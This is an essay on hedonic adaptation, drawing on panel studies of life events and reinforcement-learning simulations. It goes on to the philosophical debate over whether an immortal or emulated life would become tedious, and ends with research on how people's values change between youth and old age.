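Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a theory that the psychologist Harry Helson first developed for perception. People judge a weight as heavy or light against a standard, which is a weighted geometric mean of the weights they have lifted before. If someone has lifted 2 and 8 kilograms, and each lift counts equally, the standard is 4 kilograms, so 5 kilograms feels heavy. After two more lifts of 16 kilograms each, the standard rises to 8 kilograms, so 5 kilograms feels light.

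In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge their circumstances against a standard set by their past experience. An improvement pleases people because it exceeds their standard, but it also raises the standard, so the pleasure fades. Staying happy would take an endless supply of improvements, which they called the hedonic treadmill. If every past experience counted equally, a standard built up over 300 years would change much more slowly than one built up over 30, and an improvement would please a very old mind for longer. If recent experience counts most, age would make little difference.

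Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 people who had won large sums with 22 people who hadn't and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the 22 people who hadn't won, and took less pleasure in everyday events. Psychologists have also cited the study as evidence that paralysed people were not much less happy than others.

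The study is too weak to support that conclusion. By the usual statistical standards, a comparison of two groups of 22 reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the winners could have become a fair amount happier without the study detecting it. Nor did anyone measure how happy the participants were beforehand. Outgoing people tend to be happier than average, and they may also be more likely to do things that cause spinal injuries. If so, accident victims could lose a good deal of happiness and still appear nearly average afterwards.

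### Marriage, bereavement and unemployment

In panel studies, researchers avoid this problem by asking the same people the same questions every year. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used a German panel from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each person's answers around an event with their answers at other times, so if cheerful people were more likely to marry, their cheerfulness would not be counted as an effect of marriage. They also adjusted for income, health and employment.

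Satisfaction fell most after the death of a husband or wife, but most of the drop was gone after two years. Satisfaction peaked around the year of a wedding and then subsided, within a couple of years according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's ups and downs may stick*. Five years or more after a divorce, people were more satisfied than at their own baseline. A new baby raised mothers' satisfaction for a while, but by the time the child was two or three, both parents were below their baseline, and they stayed there. Clark and colleagues count this as complete adaptation, which is an odd term for a lasting drop below baseline.

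Unemployment was different. The table gives its effect in points on the 0–10 scale, compared with being outside the labour force.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

Men in work were 0.23 points above the same reference level, so a man who became unemployed lost about one point, somewhat more than the 0.82 associated with a major health problem. He was hardly better off after four years. The last two figures for women are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but few women in the panel were unemployed for that long. Dismissal itself had no lasting effect once the researchers adjusted for being out of work.

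These results depend on the baseline. Men's satisfaction was already lower than usual four years before a divorce, and the same was true before unemployment. Comparing people five years after a divorce with themselves in the last year of the marriage would therefore overstate their recovery. The results also depend on the statistical model. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their coauthor Richard Lucas had earlier found only partial recovery from divorce in the same German panel. Failing to rule out complete adaptation is weaker than demonstrating it, especially for widowers, because the sample included only 123 of them.

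Averages can also hide differences between people. Lucas, Clark and colleagues, in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years and found that, on average, they moved back towards their baseline after marital changes, but that individuals varied widely. If half of all widows ended up one point happier than before and the other half ended up one point less happy, the average would show complete adaptation even though no widow had returned to her baseline.

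Lucas also studied people who became disabled. He followed 679 people in one national panel for an average of about seven years before and seven years after the disability began, and 272 in another for a shorter time. Their happiness fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used a different statistical model on one of the same panels and found considerable adaptation. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping very different disabilities together. In a doctoral thesis on British data, Poole (2022) found that changes in wellbeing depended most on severity, which he measured by counting the areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulty.

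Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people. They distinguished between how people judge their lives and how they feel day to day. Most events affected people's judgements more strongly and more consistently than their feelings, and the size of the effects did not depend on how desirable an event was supposed to be. A man who has been out of work for three years may laugh as often as he used to but still think his life has gone badly, in which case he has adapted by one measure but not by the other.

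Newer work pays more attention to timing and to differences between people. *Modelling non-linear personality change surrounding transitions* tests several statistical approaches on widowhood in a Dutch panel that ran from 2007 to 2023. Participants reported their marital status every month but their life satisfaction only once a year. A woman whose husband dies the day after she fills in the yearly questionnaire has almost a year to recover before she answers again, so her worst months never enter the data. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* notes that people differ markedly in how strongly and for how long an event affects them, and it separates events that people help to bring about, such as divorce, from those they can't control, such as bereavement. *Navigating life's twists and turns* found that the link between life events and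 wellbeing was weaker the longer ago the event had happened. This is consistent with adaptation, but the study surveyed people only once, so it could not track changes in anyone's feelings over time.

### A set point that can move

The original treadmill theory predicts that people stay close to neutral. The German panel contradicts this, because the most common answer was 8 out of 10 and only about 7 per cent of answers were below 5. In later theories, therefore, each person has their own baseline, called the set point, which depends mainly on genes and personality. An outgoing, calm person would return to a higher level than an anxious one.

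The panel studies led to a further revision. Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that happiness is stable for most people but can change lastingly. An emulation of a cheerful person would therefore probably start with an advantage, but might lose it for good if its circumstances were bad enough. We don't know how long such a loss could last, because the longest category in the German analysis is "five years or more" and few people in the panel could be followed for close to its full twenty years.

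### Why a mind might adapt

A creature that never got used to anything might seem better off. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used computer simulations to look for what it would lose. Their agents learned by trial and error to find food on a small grid. Each step on the food square counted as 1 towards the agent's score, but the signal that the agent learned from could be different from the score:

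signal = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the reward the agent has learned to expect from that action, and ρ is the agent's fixed aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. The middle term produces habituation because it adds nothing when the agent fully expects the reward. The last term produces comparison because it counts any reward below the aspiration level as a loss.

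The researchers searched for the best settings for each kind of agent and recorded the average score over its lifetime. In one version, the food stayed in the same place for all 2,500 steps. In another, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved every 1,250 steps.

| The agent learns from | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
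| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agent dissatisfied with every empty square it had visited, which drove it to try new ones. Habituation made little difference while the food stayed put but helped when the food moved. An agent that learned only from reward came to value the food square very highly and kept returning long after the food had gone. Agents that habituated valued the square less and gave it up sooner.

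Dubey and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that an agent's happiness is the signal it learns from. On that assumption, the most successful agents in their simulations were somewhat unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be pleased with every empty square and would most likely never find the food. An agent with very high aspirations would come to expect the worst everywhere, and also did poorly. These agents were simple learners with no other incentive to explore, whereas a designer could give an agent a bonus for visiting new places. The simulations therefore suggest why discontent might have been useful to our ancestors, but they don't show that a capable mind needs it.

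Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks a related question about agents that choose their own goals. An agent that simply maximised reward would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach, like a runner who finishes a maze and then stays at the exit to enjoy having won. Gershman proposes that agents pursue expected prediction error, the amount by which a goal should turn out better than they currently estimate:

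expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

Suppose that learning a song is worth 10 and a singer expects it to be worth 6. If its appeal to her is the prediction error, the difference between those values, it starts at 4. Once she knows exactly what the song is worth, its appeal is zero and she looks for another. This resembles the program in which Yu and colleagues rewarded an agent only while it still had something to learn. In a fuller version, Gershman combines true value with prediction error. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the song's appeal starts at 5.2 and falls to 2 as she learns its worth. An agent of this kind that had nothing left to learn would go back to whatever was most valuable.

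The proposal is still a theory, and Gershman says it is not yet a practical algorithm. He supports it with the lottery study, which is weak evidence for the reasons above. An experiment in which gamblers' momentary wellbeing depended on recent prediction errors is better evidence, though it doesn't show effects over years. Any theory based on surprise alone has trouble explaining why long-term unemployment continues to make people unhappy, because a man in his fourth year without work can hardly be surprised by it. Comparison explains this more easily. If he still compares his life with the one he had, or with his employed neighbours' lives, the gap doesn't shrink as he gets used to unemployment.

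### Whether a pleasure wears out

Whether adaptation would use up the pleasures of a very long life depends on how well they recover between uses. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that each time a man listens to a record, he loses a share d of the pleasure it could still give him. The missing pleasure is his deficit, and a fraction q of it survives until he next plays the record. If the deficit before he listens is D, it rises to D + d(1 − D) afterwards, and then shrinks to q times that. It stops changing from one listening to the next when it reaches

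D = dq / (1 − (1 − d)q)

Suppose d is 0.3 and the deficit shrinks by about a tenth each day. If he plays the record every day, q is 0.905. The first four listenings give him 100, 73, 56 and 45 per cent of the original pleasure, and the deficit settles at about 0.74, which leaves 26 per cent of the pleasure. The deficit is very close to that level after ten days, so the record is hardly any duller after ten thousand. If he owns twenty such records and plays one a day in turn, he hears each one every twenty days. Then q is 0.135 and the deficit settles at about 0.04, so he can go on enjoying all of them almost as much as he did at first.

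With no recovery, q is 1 and the deficit climbs to 1, so no pleasure is left. At this rate he would notice within two weeks. A long life therefore exhausts a pleasure only if the pleasure fails to recover or if there is too little variety to give it time to recover. The variety has to be real, because playing one record may reduce the pleasure of others that sound like it. The pleasures that the philosopher John Martin Fischer calls repeatable, such as food and music, would have to recover almost fully to stay repeatable for centuries.

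Nobody knows whether repeating a pleasure permanently weakens it. If each daily use permanently removed one part in 100,000 of the pleasure that remained, about three-quarters would be left after eighty years, and anyone who noticed the difference would probably blame age or a change in taste. After 300 years, only a third would be left. Studies of ordinary lives would have great difficulty detecting a loss that slow.

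### Contentment as evidence

Adaptation also softens lasting misery. This helps people who can't change their circumstances, but it makes their contentment harder to interpret. A widow may be as satisfied with her life as she was before her husband died and still want him back more than anything. We can infer from her recovery that she can live well without him, but not that she lost little.

Lowered standards are more troubling. Dubey and colleagues' easily pleased agent felt good steadily but got no food, and a prisoner who has stopped hoping for anything beyond his cell may be similarly content. But people also adapt by improving their lives. A paralysed man who learns to drive an adapted car, finds new work and makes new friends may have regained his old satisfaction because his life really is better than it was just after the accident. We therefore need to know how someone became content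 before we can judge how strongly his contentment suggests that his life is going well.

People often adapt to their circumstances, so unhappiness that lasts for years is a strong sign that something is wrong. How someone feels in the first weeks in new surroundings is less informative. An emulation that is delighted with its virtual world after a month might only be enjoying the novelty, so whoever runs it should ask again after several years.

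The reverse case is an emulation that has sorted mail for two hundred years and says it is content. One could describe the job in full to a fresh copy of the same person and ask whether it would accept, although the copy may overestimate how bad the work would feel. Or one could let the emulation try something else for long enough to get used to it, and then let it choose between the two. There would be more reason to trust its contentment if it chose to return to sorting mail.

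## The argument that an immortal life would be tedious

Experiments could in principle show how well pleasures recover, but some philosophers think argument alone can show that a long enough life would become unbearable. In the best-known attempt, *The Makropulos case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that it is a good thing we are mortal, because anyone with a human character would eventually find an endless life intolerably boring.

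### Elina Makropulos

Williams took his example from an opera by Leoš Janáček, based on a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, a physician at the court of Emperor Rudolf II, tries out an elixir of life on her, and it stops her ageing for 300 years. She lives under a series of names, becomes a celebrated singer and has many lovers. When the opera begins, she is looking for the formula to extend her life again, but she then refuses another dose. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She dies, and a young woman destroys the formula. According to San Francisco Opera (2020), Janáček added her death to the play's story.

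Williams gives Elina Makropulos's age as 342 because he thought she had been 42 for 300 years. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) corrects this to 337, and according to Hektoen International (2026), she encountered the elixir at sixteen. Williams was 42 himself when he gave the lecture, and he thought it an admirable age to be forever.

Her boredom might have causes other than the length of her life. She alone has taken the elixir, she has to hide who she is, and she has outlived everyone she knew when she was young. An emulation living among others running at the same speed could avoid most of this. But Williams didn't think better circumstances would have saved her. He thought that having a human character at all was almost enough to make such a long life boring.

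### How the argument works

Williams starts with a man who is thinking of killing himself. The man may want his toothache treated if he is going to be alive next week, but this gives him no reason to stay alive. If he wants to see his daughter grow up, he does have a reason. Williams calls the first desire conditional, because it assumes that the man will be alive, and the second categorical, because it doesn't. Most people have many categorical desires and can lose several without losing the will to live. The same aim can be categorical for one person and conditional for another. One writer may stay alive to finish her book, while another wants to finish his only if he is going to be alive anyway.

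Williams did not number his steps, but they can be set out like this:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only if she has categorical desires.
2. Her character limits what can matter to her, so if it stays the same and she lives long enough, she will use up everything that could.
3. She will then be incurably bored and have no reason to go on.
4. For her to have a reason now to want an endless life, the person who lives it must be her, and the life must answer to the aims she has now.
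5. If her character changes enough to keep supplying new desires, the life will stop meeting those requirements.

This leaves her with a dilemma. If she stays as she is, she will end up like Elina. If she changes enough to stay interested, her earlier self, who wanted to go on living, will have gained nothing she wanted.

Step 3 assumes that a person who has run out of categorical desires will be bored. The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski makes this true by definition, since he takes "boredom" in Williams's essay to mean having no categorical desires left. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, objects that someone who slept forever without memories would also have no categorical desires, yet we wouldn't call her bored. Gorman thinks boredom is an emotional reaction to having nothing left to pursue.

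But people might react with apathy instead, and Elina's coldness sounds at least as much like apathy as boredom. Williams could drop the claim about boredom and still say she has no reason to go on, but then he would have to explain why her condition is intolerable and not merely empty.

### How much boredom is too much

Williams says that eternity would require something that made boredom unthinkable. John Martin Fischer objected that nobody demands this of an ordinary life. Hunter Steele had made a similar point in 1976, arguing that a reasonably happy man would surely accept the chance to live forever if he would be bored no more of the time than he is now. Someone bored for an hour a day would be bored for twelve and a half years out of 300, but hour for hour his life would be no worse than it is today.

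Burley (2009), in *Immortality and boredom*, answers that Williams was worried about boredom that never ends. Gorman makes the same point with two distinctions. People can be bored with one thing, such as a television series, or with everything. Their boredom can also be fleeting, when they have temporarily lost sight of what would interest them, or insurmountable, when nothing would. A child may be bored with everything on a wet Sunday, but only until a friend calls. Williams's argument requires boredom that is both general and insurmountable. Hardly anyone has experienced this, so ordinary boredom is a poor guide to how likely or how bad it would be.

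Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, object that Williams's account of how boredom arises is psychologically unrealistic. They distinguish situational boredom from habitual boredom. A clerk who finds his filing tedious is bored by his situation, and different work may cure him. Williams's argument requires everyone to become habitually bored eventually, and repetition alone may not cause that. The experiments on monotonous tasks give limited support to the objection, since breaks and changes of task usually help. Williams could reply that the people in those experiments had other things to go back to, so the results don't show what would happen to someone who has exhausted everything.

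### Total absorption and a cure for boredom

Williams considers two ways of escaping boredom. The first is an activity so absorbing that a person could never be bored, and philosophers have often suggested intellectual enquiry. Williams answers that the activity must suit the person. A mathematician may look forward to an eternity of proofs, but this offers nothing to a man who loves football and his grandchildren. If the mathematician became so absorbed in her work that she never thought of anything else, it would also be hard to see why she should regard that future as a continuation of her own life.

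The second escape is to remove the capacity for boredom, by drugs or, in an emulation, by altering the model. Williams objects that boredom in an endless life would be a reaction "almost perceptual in character", through which a person notices how poor her relation to the world has become. Removing the boredom would not improve that relation, just as a pill for anxiety does not reduce the debt that a man is anxious about. Williams adds that people can fail to be bored because they notice or reflect too little, and he suspects this is why the totally absorbed immortal is content.

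If boredom is like perception, though, it can be mistaken. Someone who became bored with every book after two pages would have good reason to accept a cure. On the opportunity-cost theory, a person who had exhausted everything would also be wrong to feel bored, since she would have no better alternative, and removing the feeling would correct an error. Williams therefore has to mean that boredom registers how poor her life is, whatever the alternatives.

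In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from the boringness of a life. He thinks advanced technology could abolish the feeling, leaving open whether a life without it might still be boring. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man whose mind runs on a computer alters it so that he is enthralled by carving table legs, and he carves many thousands of them. Most readers would say his life has become boring, even though he isn't bored.

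It is harder to say what is wrong with the carver's life. If interest depends only on the person, nothing is wrong with it. If some lives really are more interesting than others, he is missing something he can't detect. But Bostrom points out that people make their greatest discoveries in infancy, when they learn that objects and other people exist. By that measure an adult's life is already rather dull, yet hardly anyone thinks adult life isn't worth living. A further decline over 300 years might therefore be a loss without being a reason to stop living.

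### Pleasures that can be repeated

The philosopher Christine Overall imagines an immortal dog that wakes every morning to breakfast and a walk, and would probably be happy to go on forever. Fischer thinks something similar could be true of us. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people have little wish to repeat, from repeatable ones such as good food, music and sex. For example, a man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can may have no reason to climb it again. Fischer argues that repeatable pleasures, suitably varied and spread out, could give someone a reason to go on living, though he doesn't claim they would make a full or admirable life.

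Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. Water is a weak example because thirst renews the desire for it, and Williams would call that desire conditional. Music is a better example, since someone might want to stay alive to hear *The Marriage of Figaro* again. Derek Parfit reportedly said that he never tired of the opera, but his testimony covers only a few decades, too short a time to reveal a very slow loss of pleasure.

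Gorman has a different objection, that boredom comes from a lack of interest rather than a lack of pleasure. A person could enjoy every meal and still find her life dull. That seems right, but Fischer needs only to show that she would have some reason to continue. If she looks forward to tomorrow's concert and would be sorry to miss it, she has a reason, even if she wants more from her life.

### Whether a person's interests run out

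Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and his followers imagine a person's projects as the books in a large library, all of which an immortal would eventually read. But people keep writing books. New diseases appear for doctors to cure, and new people are born who might become friends. Readers can also return to an old novel and find more in it after living longer.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that this would help. He suggests that after a million years of mathematics, a person might meet a problem she had never solved and still not care, because it would not be new in a way that could engage her. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats experiences as supplies of information. They think it would be bizarre for someone to say that they had had many friends and had got what there was to get out of them.

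Gorman defends Williams by arguing that although there may be endlessly many things to do, each person can care about only some of them. Ruling out a few pursuits as contrary to someone's character isn't enough for Williams's argument, because infinitely many would remain. Gorman suggests that what people can come to care about depends on what they have cared about before. A love of crosswords may lead to an interest in the history of words and then to Latin. After thousands of years, a person might reach a point where no new pursuit appealed to her.

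An immortal woman could still take up tennis to ward off boredom. Gorman thinks this wouldn't work, because she would care about tennis only for the sake of something else, as an air passenger cares about finding his seat. This is too strict as it stands, since many adults love the piano even though they started only because their parents made them take lessons. But someone who starts this way must eventually come to care about the activity for its own sake, and Williams would say that a very old mind could no longer do so.

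Gorman also thinks that Williams is wrong about some desires, because fulfilling them does not end them. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can succeed and then want the same thing again. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will meet different needs on different days. The painter may still lose interest if her improvements become too small to notice, but Williams offers no proof that this must happen to everyone.

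Whether someone would run out of interests therefore depends on the person. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Connie Rosati's remark that some people seem to find almost everything interesting. Gorman agrees that such people might enjoy living forever, but adds that nobody can know after only eighty years that she is one of them. Larry Temkin thinks he would find immortality tedious, while Frances Kamm told him that she never tires of art museums. Both are extrapolating from a short life, and their confidence may be better evidence of their temperaments than of how they would feel over the next thousand years.

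### Desires that come back

Wisnewski accepts that an immortal might use up every categorical desire, but argues that some could revive. He imagines wanting to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After nearly a million years he succeeds and sinks into boredom. A few centuries later someone invents a new instrument, and he has something to live for again.

Burley replies that this desire would bring little satisfaction. If Gulliver raced the tiny Lilliputians, he would win at a brisk walk and have nothing to be proud of. An immortal musician has a similar advantage over mortal rivals. But Burley's objection assumes that the rivals are mortal and that the musician wants to beat them. It would not apply to emulations competing with others that had practised for just as long, or to someone who simply liked learning instruments.

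Gorman raises the more general difficulty that the new instruments would have to be different enough to be interesting, and a trumpet with a slightly longer bell might not be. The centuries of waiting are also a problem, although someone could pause an emulation until there was a new instrument to play, and it would experience no delay.

Wisnewski also suggests that an immortal person could want to experience every possible bodily pleasure, and that new technology would keep reviving this desire. Burley objects that this confuses new pleasures with new ways of producing them. If a virtual beach feels just like a real one, someone who is tired of beaches gains nothing from it.

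Forgetting could renew old desires even if nothing new were invented. Gorman suggests that after a thousand years away from the piano, a person might have forgotten why she tired of it and enjoy learning it again. A limited number of interests could then last forever if she cycled through them slowly enough. But she might remember just enough to spoil it, and even if she remembered nothing, she could work out that she had probably done it all before. Some people would find this futile and others wouldn't care. Forgetting also removes part of the benefit of a long life, because a person who keeps only her last hundred years of memories never has more than a century of experience to draw on, even if she lives for 3,000 years.

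### Fun theory

In his essays on fun theory (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether the supply of worthwhile challenges could run out. He argues that learning is fun but uses up fun, because nobody can have the same insight twice. Quick learners use up fun sooner because they see that different problems have the same solution. A child can play noughts and crosses for weeks, but an adult who has understood the game knows in advance how it will go.

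Yudkowsky's solution is for minds to grow. Humans can enjoy far more kinds of challenge than chimpanzees can, more than the difference in brain size would suggest. He expects each increase in intelligence to open up new challenges much faster than a mind could get through them. He also thinks the supply is endless. The busy beaver problem, for example, is to find the longest time a computer program of a given size can run and still eventually stop. No single method can solve this for every size, so there will always be larger cases that require new ideas.

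This shows that puzzles would never run out, but not that anyone would keep caring about them. Kagan's jaded mathematician could admit that the next case needs a new idea and still not want to look for one.

Growth might also use up the available resources. Yudkowsky calculates that if minds needed exponentially increasing resources to keep their lives good, they could live for only some thousands of years, even with whole galaxies at their disposal. If a mind had to grow by, say, 1 per cent a year, it would be about twenty times its original size after 300 years and about nine trillion times after 3,000. Even twentyfold growth raises Williams's dilemma again, because the resulting mind might have little in common with the person who wanted to live on.

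### Changing in order to stay interested

People often avoid boredom by changing. Aaron Smuts argues that a life can consist of overlapping desires, with new ones replacing those that fade, and that Williams has no good reason to demand more of an immortal. Williams needs steps 4 and 5 to answer him.

Fischer calls the two requirements in step 4 the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. The identity condition alone does little to support Williams's argument. Tanyi and Karlander (2013) explain in *Immortal Curiosity* that if a person remains the same as long as her body continues, she can change her desires without becoming someone else. Williams therefore relies on the attractiveness condition, which requires that the future life appeal to her now. He considers Teiresias, who in Greek myth lived as both a man and a woman, as a model of someone who might pass through endlessly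 varied lives. Williams concludes that such a being would be a phenomenon and not a person if he had no lasting character.

The demand is too strong if it means that every later aim must appeal to us in advance. A student of twenty may be appalled to learn that at sixty he will care mostly about his allotment and the parish council, but he still has reason to want to reach sixty. Williams allowed for this in a later essay, where he wrote that some futures lie beyond the horizon of a person's present interest, but that she might recover an interest in one if she could see the series of changes leading to it. The student might feel differently if he knew that he would move to a village, make friends there and help to save its school.

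Tanyi and Karlander argue that Williams overlooks curiosity. A curious woman can want to find things out without knowing what they will be. If her curiosity lasted 300 years, her later enquiries would satisfy an aim she has now, even if their subjects would seem strange to her today. This argument is less help to someone with a more specific aim. The composer who had herself copied to write operas gets little of what she wanted if she ends up gardening instead, even if she is happy doing it.

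Gorman reads the two conditions differently, as limits on which desires a person can acquire. On that reading, Smuts's objection fails, because Williams allows people to replace their desires and denies only that the supply of replacements is endless. But the whole argument then depends on the claim that each person's interests run out, which Gorman doesn't think is true of everyone.

A person can also keep her aims while the world changes around her. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, sees a hint of this danger in Williams's essay and develops it as a separate problem for people who live very long. The outside world would seem to change slowly to a fast emulation, so it would pose little danger of this kind, but a society of other fast emulations might change a great deal.

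### Endless lives and very long ones

Any limited stock of interests runs out in an endless life. To show that a life of 300 years would be tedious, Williams would also have to show that the stock is small. Suppose a woman could care about twenty pursuits, one after another, for 25 years each. They would last her 500 years, which is plenty for a life of 300 years but far too little for one of 3,000. The total also depends on whether later pursuits hold her interest as long as earlier ones. If the first lasted 25 years and each one after that lasted half as long as the one before, even an infinite number would last only 50 years. Nobody has measured whether interests shorten in this way.

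Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that 300 years is too short for everyone to run out of things that interest them. The supply of novels supports this view, since a person who read one a week would get through only about 15,600 in that time. In 3,000 years she would read 156,000, and might well start to find them alike. Greene's *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) also disputes the claim that boredom would be unavoidable if our lives were much longer.

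The case against changing one's character, by contrast, doesn't depend on living forever. People can lose the aims they had at twenty by the time they are seventy, so this half of the dilemma could easily apply to someone who lived 300 years.

Endless life may not be possible. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortals, who cannot die, from medical immortals, who don't age or fall ill but can still die in accidents. One researcher calculated that medical immortals would live for 5,775 years on average. If their risk of death stayed constant, about 95 per cent would survive 300 years and about 59 per cent would survive 3,000.

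The difference also affects whether someone should accept the elixir. Gorman describes a choice in which an endless life has infinite value if it stays interesting and infinite negative value if it becomes permanently boring. The expected value is then undefined, because the two infinities cannot be added. With a limited span, the expected value can be calculated. The table below uses invented numbers. Each interesting year counts as +1, each bored year counts as −2, and there is an even chance that a person will become permanently bored after 150 years.

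| Length of life | Expected value if she must live the whole span | Expected value if she can stop when permanently bored |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 75 | 225 |
| 3,000 years | −1,275 | 1,575 |
| Endless | undefined | infinite |

Being able to end a life matters more than how long it lasts. *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) attributes to Williams the view that it would be better to die before becoming indifferent to everything. Even if he is right, that is no reason to refuse the good years beforehand. Elina could end her life by declining the elixir. An emulation might need its operator's consent to die, and it would also have to recognise that its boredom was permanent, which is hard for a mind that has been bored many times and has always recovered.

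## How far values change between youth and old age

Williams thought that a long enough life would either bore people or change them. Psychologists have asked adults what matters to them, then asked the same people again years later, which gives a rough idea of how far values change over an ordinary lifetime.

### Ten values in a circle

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes ten basic values, the broad goals that people treat as guiding principles, and sorts them into four groups.

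| Group | Basic values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Exploring, creating and taking risks |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Gaining a strong position in society |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | A safe and predictable environment |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring for other people, including strangers |

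Hedonism lies on the border between the first two groups. Protecting the environment, confusingly, belongs to universalism and not to conservation.

The groups form a circle in the order of the table, with self-transcendence next to openness to change. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who pursues achievement can often gain power too, but a woman who takes a risky job abroad for the excitement gives up some security. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that evidence from over 500 samples in almost 100 countries supports the theory. But the circle describes groups of people better than individuals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites a European study in which the values of more than 30 per cent of people did not fit the circle.

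Some people rate every value as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. If she gives security a 6 and her average is 5, her score for security is +1. These scores show her priorities, but one score can rise only if another falls.

### Three kinds of stability

Values can stay the same in one sense and change in another. Suppose three people rate three values from 1 to 7 at age 25 and again at 65.

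| | Security | Stimulation | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
| Ben | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 |
| Carla | 4 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 2 |

Mean-level change is a change in the group's average. The average for security rises from 3 to 5, while the average for achievement stays at 3. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another, measured by the correlation between their scores on the two occasions. For security the correlation is 1, because Carla still cares about it most and Anna least. For achievement it is −1, because Anna and Carla have swapped positions, even though the average is the same.

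Researchers can also compare how each person ranks their own values on the two occasions. Anna, Ben and Carla all put stimulation above security at 25 and below it at 65, even though the rank-order stability of both values is perfect. This comparison should matter most to someone about to be copied, because she could come to prefer safety to adventure and still value adventure more than her old classmates do.

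### Age and year of birth

Many social scientists have believed that values settle in early adulthood, after what the political scientist Ronald Inglehart called the formative years and others have called the impressionable years. Surveys seem to contradict this, because older people on average give more weight to conservation and self-transcendence than younger people do, and less to openness to change and self-enhancement.

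A single survey can't show whether people's values change as they age. In a 2020 survey, the 70-year-olds were born around 1950 and the 30-year-olds around 1990. If the older group cares more about security, they may have come to care about it as they aged, or they may have cared about it since their childhood in the years after the Second World War. Psychologists have tended to choose the first explanation and political scientists the second, often for the same pattern of answers.

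The study by Gvirtz and colleagues has this limitation even though it used answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, who had taken an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. The researchers charted how values differ with age and also tried to predict people's ages from their values. The four groups of values accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in age, the ten basic values for 10 per cent, and the 20 individual questions for 12 per cent. Combining questions loses information because some questions about the same value are related to age in opposite ways. For example, two questions measure conformity, but with the other answers held constant, people who cared about showing respect tended to be older and people who cared about behaving properly tended to be younger.

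Models that used answers to individual questions identified the older of two random people about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy reached 70 per cent only for pairs more than twenty years apart in age. The differences associated with age are therefore small compared with the differences among people of the same age. The average participant was 27, so the study provides much better evidence about young adults than about old ones.

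### Following the same people

Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels. One followed 242 supporters of the peace movement, most of them highly educated, for 18 years from an average age of 28. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years. They were about 21 on average at the start, and only 22 per cent of them gave answers spanning the whole period. The table shows the estimated changes in points. Its general-population figures are for people without higher education.

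| | Peace movement, 1999–2017 (nine-point scale) | General population, 1990–2016 (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Openness to change | 0 (down 0.18, then back) | −0.43 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.20 | −0.35 |

These changes are moderate. The rise in conservation among the peace activists was about two-fifths of a standard deviation. A person who was average at 28 and changed as much as the group did would care more about conservation at 46 than roughly 65 per cent of the group did at the start. In the general population, most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.

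The general survey did not use Schwartz's questionnaire, so the researchers measured conservation by how important people thought it was to have children and a happy relationship. Many people start families between 21 and 45, and a new father who says that children matter to him hasn't necessarily become more attached to tradition. This measure had begun to fall by 2016, when participants were in their mid-forties. The peace activists did rate social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their sample, though smaller, is better evidence about conservation.

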